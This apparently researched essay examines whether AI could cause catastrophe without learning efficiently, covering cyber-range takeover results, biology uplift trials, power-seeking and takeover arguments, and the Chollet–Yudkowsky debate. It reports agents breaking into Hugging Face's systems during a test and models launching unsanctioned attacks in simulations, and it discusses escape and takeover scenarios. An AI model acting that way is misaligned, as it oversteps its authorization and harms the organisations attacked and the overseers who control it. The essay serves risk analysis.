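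In their model, researchers improve algorithms, which lets them train more capable models with the same computing power. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More capable models then help researchers find the next improvement. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

Loop strength = (progress in algorithms per unit of research effort) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

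Each term is a ratio of percentage changes. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people or chips. If it is below 1, the feedback still helps, but its effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Dividing 9% by 15% gives a loop strength of about 0.6. In a simplified picture, a 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, and the total levels off at 2.5%.

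This is the most careful published attempt to answer the question, but its numbers are weak. The 9% comes from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. In a July note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

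Two features of the model bear on efficient learning. The first is the computing power that experiments use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A research agent that needs 1,000 experiments to learn what another learns from ten will use far more computing power. So an inefficient learner could slow the loop down even if it were easy to copy, because the copies would have to share the same chips.

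The loop in which AI speeds up AI research also doesn't need broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, and many of them involve work that a machine can check, such as making code run faster. A system with a lot of stored skill at optimization could therefore speed up AI research without being able to learn new jobs efficiently. But the speedup may be short-lived. If training consists of two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one, then even making that step free cuts the total cost by only half, and the cost can't fall further until somebody improves the other step.

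If the other step were learning efficiency itself, a system that needs a lot of data might still find the improvement. Evolution took an immense amount of trial and error to produce people, who Chollet says are born knowing very little but able to learn very efficiently. Karnofsky's route to PASTA follows the same pattern, with costly training first and quick learning afterwards. The loop could then produce efficient learning without needing it to start, provided that research agents can find it with the number of experiments a company can afford.

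## Could broad skill without efficient learning cause a catastrophe?

People who worry about AI catastrophes have in mind events such as an engineered pandemic, an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument that a system could cause one without learning efficiently has three premises:

1. To do great harm, a system has to perform very well at particular tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, and it needs no other ability.
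2. A developer can buy high performance at a task with enough training data.
3. Data for the dangerous tasks exists, or developers can generate it.

If all three are true, a system that needs a lot of data to learn could cause a catastrophe, and its inefficient learning would only have made it more expensive to build.

People often state the first premise more cautiously, as the claim that great harm requires high performance. That version is easier to accept, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because great harm might require efficient learning as well. A burglar, for example, has to be able to pick locks, but also has to be able to respond if the owner comes home early.

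The premises are also more plausible for some kinds of harm than for others. In misuse, a person directs the system to cause harm. In loss of control, the system causes harm that nobody directed. In gradual displacement, people hand over decisions until they no longer run their own institutions.

### Definitions based on effects

Researchers who study these risks often avoid the term AGI and define the AI they worry about by what it could do to the world. In 2016 Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The steam engine helped cause the industrial revolution without being able to learn, so an AI that learns inefficiently could qualify.

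Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, objected that this definition describes the outcome he wanted to forecast and not its cause. He therefore described a type of system, which he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware), by three properties:

| Property | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion |
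| Agentic planning | Make and carry out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world |
| Strategic awareness | Have a model good enough to predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people |

AlphaGo plans its moves, so it has the second property, but it lacks the third because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith says that an APS system doesn't have to be AGI and may consist of many smaller systems. He doesn't assume that it can keep learning after training. He also complains that people who contrast AGI with narrow AI tend to confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. He lists learning with planning and communicating when he explains how people came to dominate other species, but it isn't one of the three properties that define an APS system.

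Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not then stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. They argue that a system might become prepotent by doing science better than all our experts together, by copying itself very quickly, or by manipulating whole nations. They compare a self-copying system to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

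None of these definitions mentions learning efficiency, but it could still matter, because they are based on an effect and leave open what a system needs to produce it. If people keep trying new ways to stop a system, it may have to learn quickly to remain unstoppable. Carlsmith admits that his threshold probably includes some systems too weak to be threatening, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

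### Breaking into computer networks

The second and third premises are easiest to defend for hacking. A program can usually check whether an attack worked, so a developer can generate many practice tasks, as with proofs in Lean. In one common exercise, the attacker must retrieve text hidden in a protected system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built longer exercises. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger defences and no weaknesses planted by AISI.

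| Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
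| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

The third and fourth rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Zero Energy run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

A success rate of 3 in 10 would be far too low for a bookkeeper, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the attempts were independent, ten tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The Last Ones was easier than a real attack, though, because nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness.

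Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports two other limits of the test. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. At that price, one attempt on each of 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000.

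Help Net Security also quotes AISI's finding that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier simulations. So the most impressive evidence of dangerous skill comes from models that can also work out unfamiliar problems on the spot. That makes it poor evidence that stored skill alone could cause a catastrophe.

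Stored skill may be enough against weak defences, while strong ones may take some learning during the attack. Opus 4.6 scored less than 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet on average it got halfway through the weakly defended network. Astra did far better than Sol on the games, and only Astra could take over the hardened network. But this compares only three models, and Astra may know more about hacking than Sol does.

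OpenAI's own tests of Astra were partly designed to rule out memorization. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber rating in its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that no model had received the rating before.

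Astra got a perfect score on a public test of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen them in training. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra still did far better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. But a new flaw can be an old kind of mistake in a new place, so a system might find many of them through stored skill alone. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its rating obliged it to strengthen its safeguards, and AISI's later results support that rating.

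Taking over one company's network is not a catastrophe, which would probably require an attack on many networks at once or on the machinery that supplies power and water. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. These skills also spread beyond the companies that paid for them. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model it tested, which anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking.

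### Making a biological weapon

Developers can also give models knowledge of biology through training data. AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts, who had worked without them. The models working alone often did better still.

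Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

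The trial is good evidence that the models didn't help enormously, but they may still have helped somewhat. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

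Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they mostly lacked knowledge that comes from watching someone work. Text contains little of this knowledge, and data on laboratory practice is slow to collect, so the third premise is much weaker here than for hacking. It could become stronger if developers found a cheap way to record and grade experiments.

But misuse involves a person, and people learn efficiently. The system can supply stored knowledge while the person notices what went wrong in the lab and adjusts. A system that needs a lot of data to learn could therefore be dangerous in the hands of a competent biologist, even if it could never run a laboratory itself. The trial recruited novices, so it provides little evidence about that combination.

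### Systems that act without permission

In a loss of control, the AI system acts without a human partner. Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary accidents such as a nuclear meltdown, where the damage may be terrible but nothing tries to prevent the clean-up. He worries about systems that seek power because it helps them reach almost any objective, and that work against people who try to stop them.

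In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as evidence of growing risk. The incident shows that capable agents can cross a boundary in the real world when told only to complete a test. It doesn't show that they were seeking lasting power, which is the behaviour Carlsmith's argument depends on.

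Later tests gave conflicting results on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI simulated the conditions of the incident and reported that Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, with its cyber safeguards off, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than Sol. The scenarios differed, so a model's good behaviour in one may not carry over to another.

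Developers already train models to write code, plan and use computers, so there is no obvious shortage of data for the abilities a runaway system would need. The weak premise is that those trained abilities would be enough. Criminals whose tools stop working can wait for a better model, but a system that had escaped its developer would have no one to retrain it. Unless and until it could get enough chips and data to retrain itself, it would have to rely on its stored skill and whatever it could learn along the way.

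Speed could make up for inefficient learning. Critch and Krueger's virus doesn't have to outlearn the animal if it spreads before the immune system responds. A system that copied itself across thousands of poorly defended networks in a day might do most of its damage before anyone devised a defence.

### Handing over decisions

For gradual displacement, even the first premise is stronger than necessary. An organization may delegate a decision to a system that is adequate and much cheaper, without it outperforming the best people. The data often exists too, because organizations record their decisions and the outcomes.

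Suppose a water company lets a model plan its repairs. The model learned from decades of records and does slightly worse than the best engineer at a tenth of the cost. Fifteen years later, the engineers who knew how to plan repairs have retired. The model has no goals of its own and nobody has misused it, but the company can no longer easily take the work back. If a drought then damages the pipes in ways the records don't cover, a model that learns poorly will handle the damage worse than one that learns well.

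Poor learning therefore makes this kind of harm worse once people depend on the machine. It might also make them less likely to become dependent, because they would see its early mistakes. Which effect is larger probably depends on how soon something unusual happens.

Critch and Krueger list the economic displacement of people and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could lead to disaster. They also describe a kind of AI that would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. There is much less evidence for this route than for hacking, partly because it would take so long. Most US firms still don't report using AI, and using it to draft emails is very different from letting it run the firm.

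### Opponents who adapt

A network attacker, unlike a bookkeeper, faces opponents who adapt. Defenders can change their systems as soon as they learn how an attack works, and the attacker's stored skill then becomes somewhat less useful, as OpenAI Five's did once ordinary players had found its weaknesses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the Zero Energy results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and urged organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days.

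His advice would be unnecessary if most organizations already did this, and an attacker can choose the ones that don't. Suppose a system's stored skill works against only 5% of 200,000 companies (the numbers are invented). An attacker using it could still break into 10,000 companies, whereas an employee who could do only 5% of a job would be useless. Unusual cases protect workers from being replaced because someone has to handle them, but an attacker can skip them.

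The objection is much stronger for an attack on a specific, well-defended target. It is also strong for any scenario where a system must hold power for years against people who know what it is doing. A system that learned poorly would have to win before its opponents worked out how to respond.

### Harms that nobody can practise

Developers can simulate an attack on a company, but nobody has data on a machine trying to take control of a country or on the release of an engineered pathogen. A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and training in it may teach a system to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

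The usual reply is that a large plan consists of smaller tasks for which data exists, such as writing persuasive messages or finding flaws in software. This is reasonable up to a point. The first astronauts to land on the Moon had rehearsed almost every part of the mission, but they could also deal with surprises and had hundreds of people on the ground helping them. A system with only stored skill would be most likely to fail when combining practised skills for the first time, because that is itself an unfamiliar task.

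This makes a plan with many steps that has to work the first time much less likely to succeed. It is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly, or when a failed attempt can itself do harm. For example, a system that tried and failed to seize a country's infrastructure could still leave its hospitals without power.

### Capability and power

Some computer scientists doubt that AGI is a meaningful milestone and object that risk arguments confuse capability with power. They define capability as what a system can do under test conditions and power as what it can bring about, which also depends on its access to networks and money, what the law lets it do, and who monitors it. On this view, no level of capability makes it impossible for people to stay in control, because they still decide how much power to give the system.

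In the Zero Energy case, for example, the models began inside the network only because of the set-up error. Mathur quotes AISI's researchers as saying that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. The public version of Astra, with its safeguards on, is also less useful to an attacker than the version AISI tested.

The distinction is a good reason not to infer a catastrophe from a test score, but a weaker reason to be confident that there won't be one, because AI systems can often get power easily. Companies give agents access to their email, code and customer records because agents can't do much useful work without it. People can also steal power on a system's behalf, and a system that is very good at hacking can get some for itself. Gradual displacement happens because people keep deciding to hand over a little more power.

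The objection applies equally to systems that learn efficiently. A data-hungry system that controls a power grid can do far more harm than an efficient learner with no access to anything. Someone who thinks poor learning in particular makes AI safe therefore needs a different argument.

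## Is the efficiency conception a reason to doubt catastrophic risk?

Many people who think of intelligence as efficient learning also think that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. In 2017 Chollet called an intelligence explosion impossible. Yann LeCun, who shares his low opinion of language models, says he isn't worried about human extinction at all. But other researchers who agree with both men that language models will never become AGI still regard AI as an overwhelming danger.

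Doubts about language models support doubts about catastrophe only with a further argument. Sceptics have offered four: that today's models aren't intelligent enough to be dangerous, that any system that relies on stored skill would fail in a changing world, that machines can't improve themselves explosively, and that if AGI requires an unknown invention, nobody can usefully prepare for it.

### What a definition can't prove

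The simplest argument for doubt is that intelligence is efficient learning and language models learn inefficiently, so they aren't intelligent and can't be a serious danger. The last step assumes that only something intelligent in this sense can do catastrophic harm. That is a claim about what causes harm, so it doesn't follow from a definition of intelligence.

In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a reason to doubt that the efficiency conception counts against catastrophic risk. Ever since the atom bomb, he wrote, people have been able to damage the planet far more than nature can, and a bomb doesn't learn. He also compared AI to the weather. People once prayed to the sun and the sea because the weather was dangerous and they couldn't predict it. We no longer think the weather is conscious, because we understand roughly how it works and can estimate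 the odds of what it will do. Barak worries about technology whose behaviour we can't fully predict and which could do great damage, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2017 reply to Chollet for MIRI. Chollet had written that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who dislikes calling this a gap in intelligence can call it something else.

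You could rescue the argument by defending the missing premise directly, and LeCun comes close to doing so.

### LeCun in autumn 2026

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the risks of AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

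LeCun's main objection to language models differs from Chollet's. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), a French report on a lecture he gave in Paris on 16 September, attributes their limits to a lack of understanding of the physical world. He wants to replace them with "world models", which would build an internal picture of their surroundings and predict how those surroundings will change, instead of predicting the next word. But he shares Chollet's interest in novelty and says future robots should be able to do things nobody trained them to do.

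Alliancy also reports that LeCun expects an intelligence greater than ours to emerge eventually, though not within three years, and that he thinks only such an intelligence could bring the dangers Amodei warns about. The second claim is the missing premise, and it is too strong. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, even though it isn't better than people at most things, and a criminal who uses a model can supply whatever general intelligence the model lacks.

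LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. He said the agents did what people had asked them to do, and the sandboxes (isolated computer systems) that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. He may be right about the cause, but someone still has to prevent them, and he also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, they will probably have more incidents, and the next agents will be more capable.

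Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces what people already know. Software is a large exception, because it includes hacking and much of AI research. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But jets are safe because manufacturers test them at length before anyone boards, so the comparison supports strict testing.

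LeCun has a better argument against the idea of a machine that wants to rule. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French summary of his views, reports that he regards the drive to dominate as a product of human evolution, not of intelligence. A chess program can play extremely well without any wish to humiliate its opponent. This undermines takeover stories in which the AI simply wants to rule, but Carlsmith's worry was about a system that seeks power because power helps with almost any objective, which doesn't require an urge to dominate. Misuse doesn't require one either, because the motive comes from the person using the system.

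If, as LeCun holds, only machines smarter than people are dangerous and language models can't become such machines, then the danger will come from whatever does. Alliancy's reporter ends by remarking that the world models LeCun wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about. LeCun answers that AI will improve gradually in many separate fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will appear suddenly. That claim about the speed of progress would need its own evidence.

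### A world that keeps changing

Chollet's view of intelligence suggests a more careful defence of the missing premise. In 2024 he wrote on X that AI developers were trying to prepare their systems for everything so that the systems would never need intelligence. He thought this strategy was bound to fail because the world keeps changing.

This objection is especially strong when it concerns power. A clerk's job may stay much the same for years, and Chollet granted that stored skill might automate work like that. But people respond to anyone who gains power over them by resisting, hiding or looking for allies. A system that had taken control of a country would face a society unlike the one that produced its training data, so its stored skill would be least reliable when the system most needed it.

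How reassuring this is depends on how long the system has to keep succeeding. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of its stored skill goes out of date each year. It would lose less than 2% of that skill during a month-long attack. If it tried to rule for ten years without learning anything, it would have about 11% left.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. For example, past experience is still a guide there to what will happen next. A system trained on very varied material may likewise have learned regularities that hold in situations it has never encountered. Chollet could fairly answer that astronauts coped because people learn efficiently, so the example shows only that a good learner can handle this much novelty.

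The people trying to stop a system can face novelty too. Yudkowsky imagined showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure and temperature are related. If a system knew something comparable that we don't, we would face a situation nobody had prepared us for, even if the system had acquired its knowledge very inefficiently.

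The argument also assumes a system that can't learn as it goes, which no longer describes the leading models well. ARC Prize tested Astra on its unfamiliar games in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize credits the results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no such tools. But an attacker would also be free to write code. (ARC Prize noted no sign that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox.)

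### No such thing as general intelligence?

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage, aiming only to show that Chollet's arguments failed, not to prove that an explosion would happen.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems, and concluded that all intelligence is specialized for particular problems. If so, nobody could build an AI that was simply more intelligent than people.

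Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because most "possible" problems have no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with methods for predicting coin flips. One of them, Laplace's rule of succession, is for a coin that may be biased by any amount. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of another head as:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

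The table compares it with two cruder methods, one that treats every sequence of flips as equally likely and one that always gives heads a 73% chance:

| Flips so far | All sequences equally likely | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 heads, 0 tails | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 50% | 73% | 67% |
| 1,000 heads, 0 tails | 50% | 73% | 99.9% |

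The first method never learns anything, even from 1,000 heads in a row. The second is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule can learn any bias, and it does only slightly worse than the first method if the coin is fair.

A person is a more general learner than Laplace's rule. If 16 flips have alternated between heads and tails, starting with heads, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 50%, but a person would be almost sure of it. Yudkowsky ranked Solomonoff induction above people. It is a mathematical ideal that can learn any pattern a short computer program could produce. Nobody could ever run it in full, but it shows that people aren't the most general learners possible.

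Chollet was right about the theorem, but some learners cope with a wider range of realistic situations than others, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that copes with a wider range than we do. His own 2019 measure also ranks learners, by averaging over the tasks that matter to people.

### Bodies, geniuses and civilization

Chollet's more modest claim, which doesn't depend on the theorem, was that intelligence develops only in a suitable setting. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he noted that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal human abilities. He concluded that improving the brain alone can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent.

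Yudkowsky replied that human brains rely on human company because our ancestors always had it, so there was no evolutionary pressure for brains that could do without it. Engineers might design a mind that needs less company. He also argued that a mind's need for some experience doesn't imply that it needs so much that progress will be slow. He asked why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

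Learning efficiency matters most at this point in their dispute. Chollet's argument works only if a system needs a lot of experience and that experience is slow to collect. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games but played them in three days. A system that had to learn from laboratory experiments, or from how a society responds to a new law, couldn't speed up its experience this way, so Chollet's argument is much stronger in those cases.

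Chollet also argued that if brainpower mattered most, people with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Barak partly agreed. He thought the people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and cited the rather sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis.

But people differ from one another far less than a machine might differ from us. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prove that people could never reach the Moon, given that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Barak added that no genius would be needed, since simulating a population of average people, but with more of them thinking faster, would speed up scientific discovery.

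Chollet next argued that civilization, not any individual, invents AI, through billions of people and their books, computers and accumulated mathematics, so a single superhuman AI could no more design its own successor than any one person could. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine badly because they can communicate only through something as slow as speech.

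The match is weaker evidence than it looks because chess needs no equipment, whereas AI research needs experiments on expensive computers, and adding a brilliant researcher doesn't add any chips. Yudkowsky has a better reply elsewhere in the same essay, where he wrote that from the outside it makes little difference whether a system is one agent or a hundred, provided it pursues its goals coherently. So a company that can run a million copies of a model doesn't need any single copy to outdo civilization.

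### Bottlenecks

The most durable part of Chollet's essay is its argument about feedback loops. Better robots build better robots, and investors who make money have more to invest, yet these loops don't explode, because some other part of the system always starts to hold them back. He thought science was the best example, since its progress had been roughly linear for decades even though each discovery gives scientists better tools. He made the same case in a later podcast interview, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, saying that recursive self-improvement is real but typically leads to a new bottleneck, not an explosion.

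Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially, which it couldn't have done if bottlenecks always stopped self-reinforcing loops. People notice what is holding them back and find ways around it. He granted that scientific progress had looked roughly linear in recent history, but blamed badly run human institutions. Barak liked much of Chollet's essay but also disagreed with him on this point. He thought science was accelerating because it feeds on itself, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers that then help physicists.

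Bottlenecks can also slow a process greatly and still leave it fast. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold without giving them proportionally more computers, and guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster. Bottlenecks would have removed 95% of the speedup, but the researchers would still do ten years' work in about ten weeks. So the existence of bottlenecks doesn't imply that we will have time to react.

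Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength of the AI research loop at 0.6. A loop with a strength below 1 fades out, so the estimate supports Chollet's view for now.

Even if Chollet was right about all of this, he would have ruled out only one route to catastrophe. Barak, for example, found talk of a new species of machines unhelpful and doubted that intelligence was the right thing to worry about, but he still saw "a nontrivial chance" of creating a technology that might eventually destroy us. He wanted research into verifying that software, whether Windows or an AI algorithm, stays within set limits.

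### Meteors and aliens

Chollet's 2024 interview with Patel set off a debate on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out which causes do the most good. One commentator argued that if Chollet was right, AI safety shouldn't be a priority, because people can prepare for a machine only if they know roughly what it will be like. On this view, researchers already have something to study if larger language models will become AGI, but if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had, their work is mostly guesswork and the money would do more good spent on mosquito nets.

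The commentator also pointed out that a well-known forecast from Open Philanthropy assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods. This was a fair complaint, since 76% of the 475 respondents to a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how an AGI modelled on the human brain might behave, agreed that language models would probably level off. He still considered AI safety work overwhelmingly valuable, and used a story to explain why.

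Byrnes argued that if language models turn out not to be AGI, that is no reason to stop preparing for AGI. In the analogy, AGI is a group of aliens who are far better than Einstein at science and far better than Jeff Bezos at business, and who are almost certainly coming to Earth. Nobody knows when they will arrive or how they will treat us, and hardly anyone cares until a scientist points to some dots in the sky and says they may be the aliens, five to ten years away. The dots, which represent language models, turn out to be small meteors. This only returns everyone to where they were before the scientist spoke, with the aliens still almost certainly coming.

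The commentator replied that we don't know any aliens are coming. They would be upset if they looked through the telescope, found only meteors, and saw people still raising money for an anti-alien laser.

Byrnes's story counters the mistake of treating bad news about language models as good news about AGI in general. It can't show that AGI is coming, because it assumes a chance of more than 90% from the start. His separate reason for expecting AGI is that the human brain runs some algorithm, so at least one design works. If you had expected AGI within ten years only because of language models, learning that they were meteors should lengthen your forecast.

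Byrnes also answered the complaint that nobody could do useful safety work. He said researchers could study brain-like designs, since the brain is known to work. They could also explain the basic dangers to the public and help companies and governments build institutions for cooperating on safety. None of this depends on language models, but some safety work does, and Byrnes criticized colleagues who used today's models to guess which companies would build the first AGI and how much computing power it would need.

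Ryan Greenblatt asked the commentator whether they thought the chance of AGI within 50 years was below 10%. The commentator felt too uncertain to give a probability. Greenblatt thought that even if AGI was a long way off, anyone trying to prevent human extinction would struggle to find a better priority than AI, with engineered diseases as the main alternative. He conceded that over longer periods, technical safety research might look weak compared with other ways of making AI go well.

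Some invented numbers show why his question is the right one. Suppose AGI, if anyone builds it, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If you think there is a 90% chance of AGI within 50 years, the risk over that period is 9%. If Chollet convinces you that language models are a dead end and you lower your 90% estimate to 50%, the risk falls to 5%, which is still enormous. It falls below 1% only if you think AGI within 50 years is less than 10% likely, and Chollet has never been that pessimistic.

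Another participant noted that Chollet's view might even make a sudden arrival of AGI more likely. If AGI mainly requires bigger models, people can estimate when it will arrive by watching data centres being built. If it requires one missing idea, somebody could have that idea at any time, and the world might already have far more computing power than the new method needs. There would then be much less warning.

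### An efficiency definition that alarmed people

Years before Chollet's paper, Yudkowsky and MIRI had defined intelligence in terms of efficiency, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards the outcomes you want. "Cross-domain" means being able to do this in many fields, including unfamiliar ones, and "efficient" means doing it with few resources, such as time and computing power.

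The two definitions measure different kinds of efficiency. Chollet's measures how much practice a system needs to gain a skill, and his formula doesn't include the system's goals or whether it achieves them. MIRI's measures how efficiently a system uses resources to achieve its goals. AlphaGo Zero scores poorly on Chollet's measure because it needed so many games to learn Go. It does better on MIRI's because it won at Go quickly and with few resources, though it could do nothing else.

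A system that scored highly on MIRI's definition of intelligence would be good at achieving its goals in many fields with few resources, which is why MIRI found the prospect frightening. So defining intelligence as a kind of efficiency doesn't make someone a sceptic about risk. Chollet and MIRI disagreed about risk because they held different beliefs about feedback loops and about how much a more intelligent system could achieve in the world.

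### How Chollet's forecasts moved

In the 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that future superhuman AIs would be "developed collectively over centuries", though he may have been including the centuries of science behind them. By 2024 he expected AGI between 2038 and 2048. Byrnes pointed out that this was slightly sooner than the median forecast of 2050 from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five, which puts AGI at around 2030.

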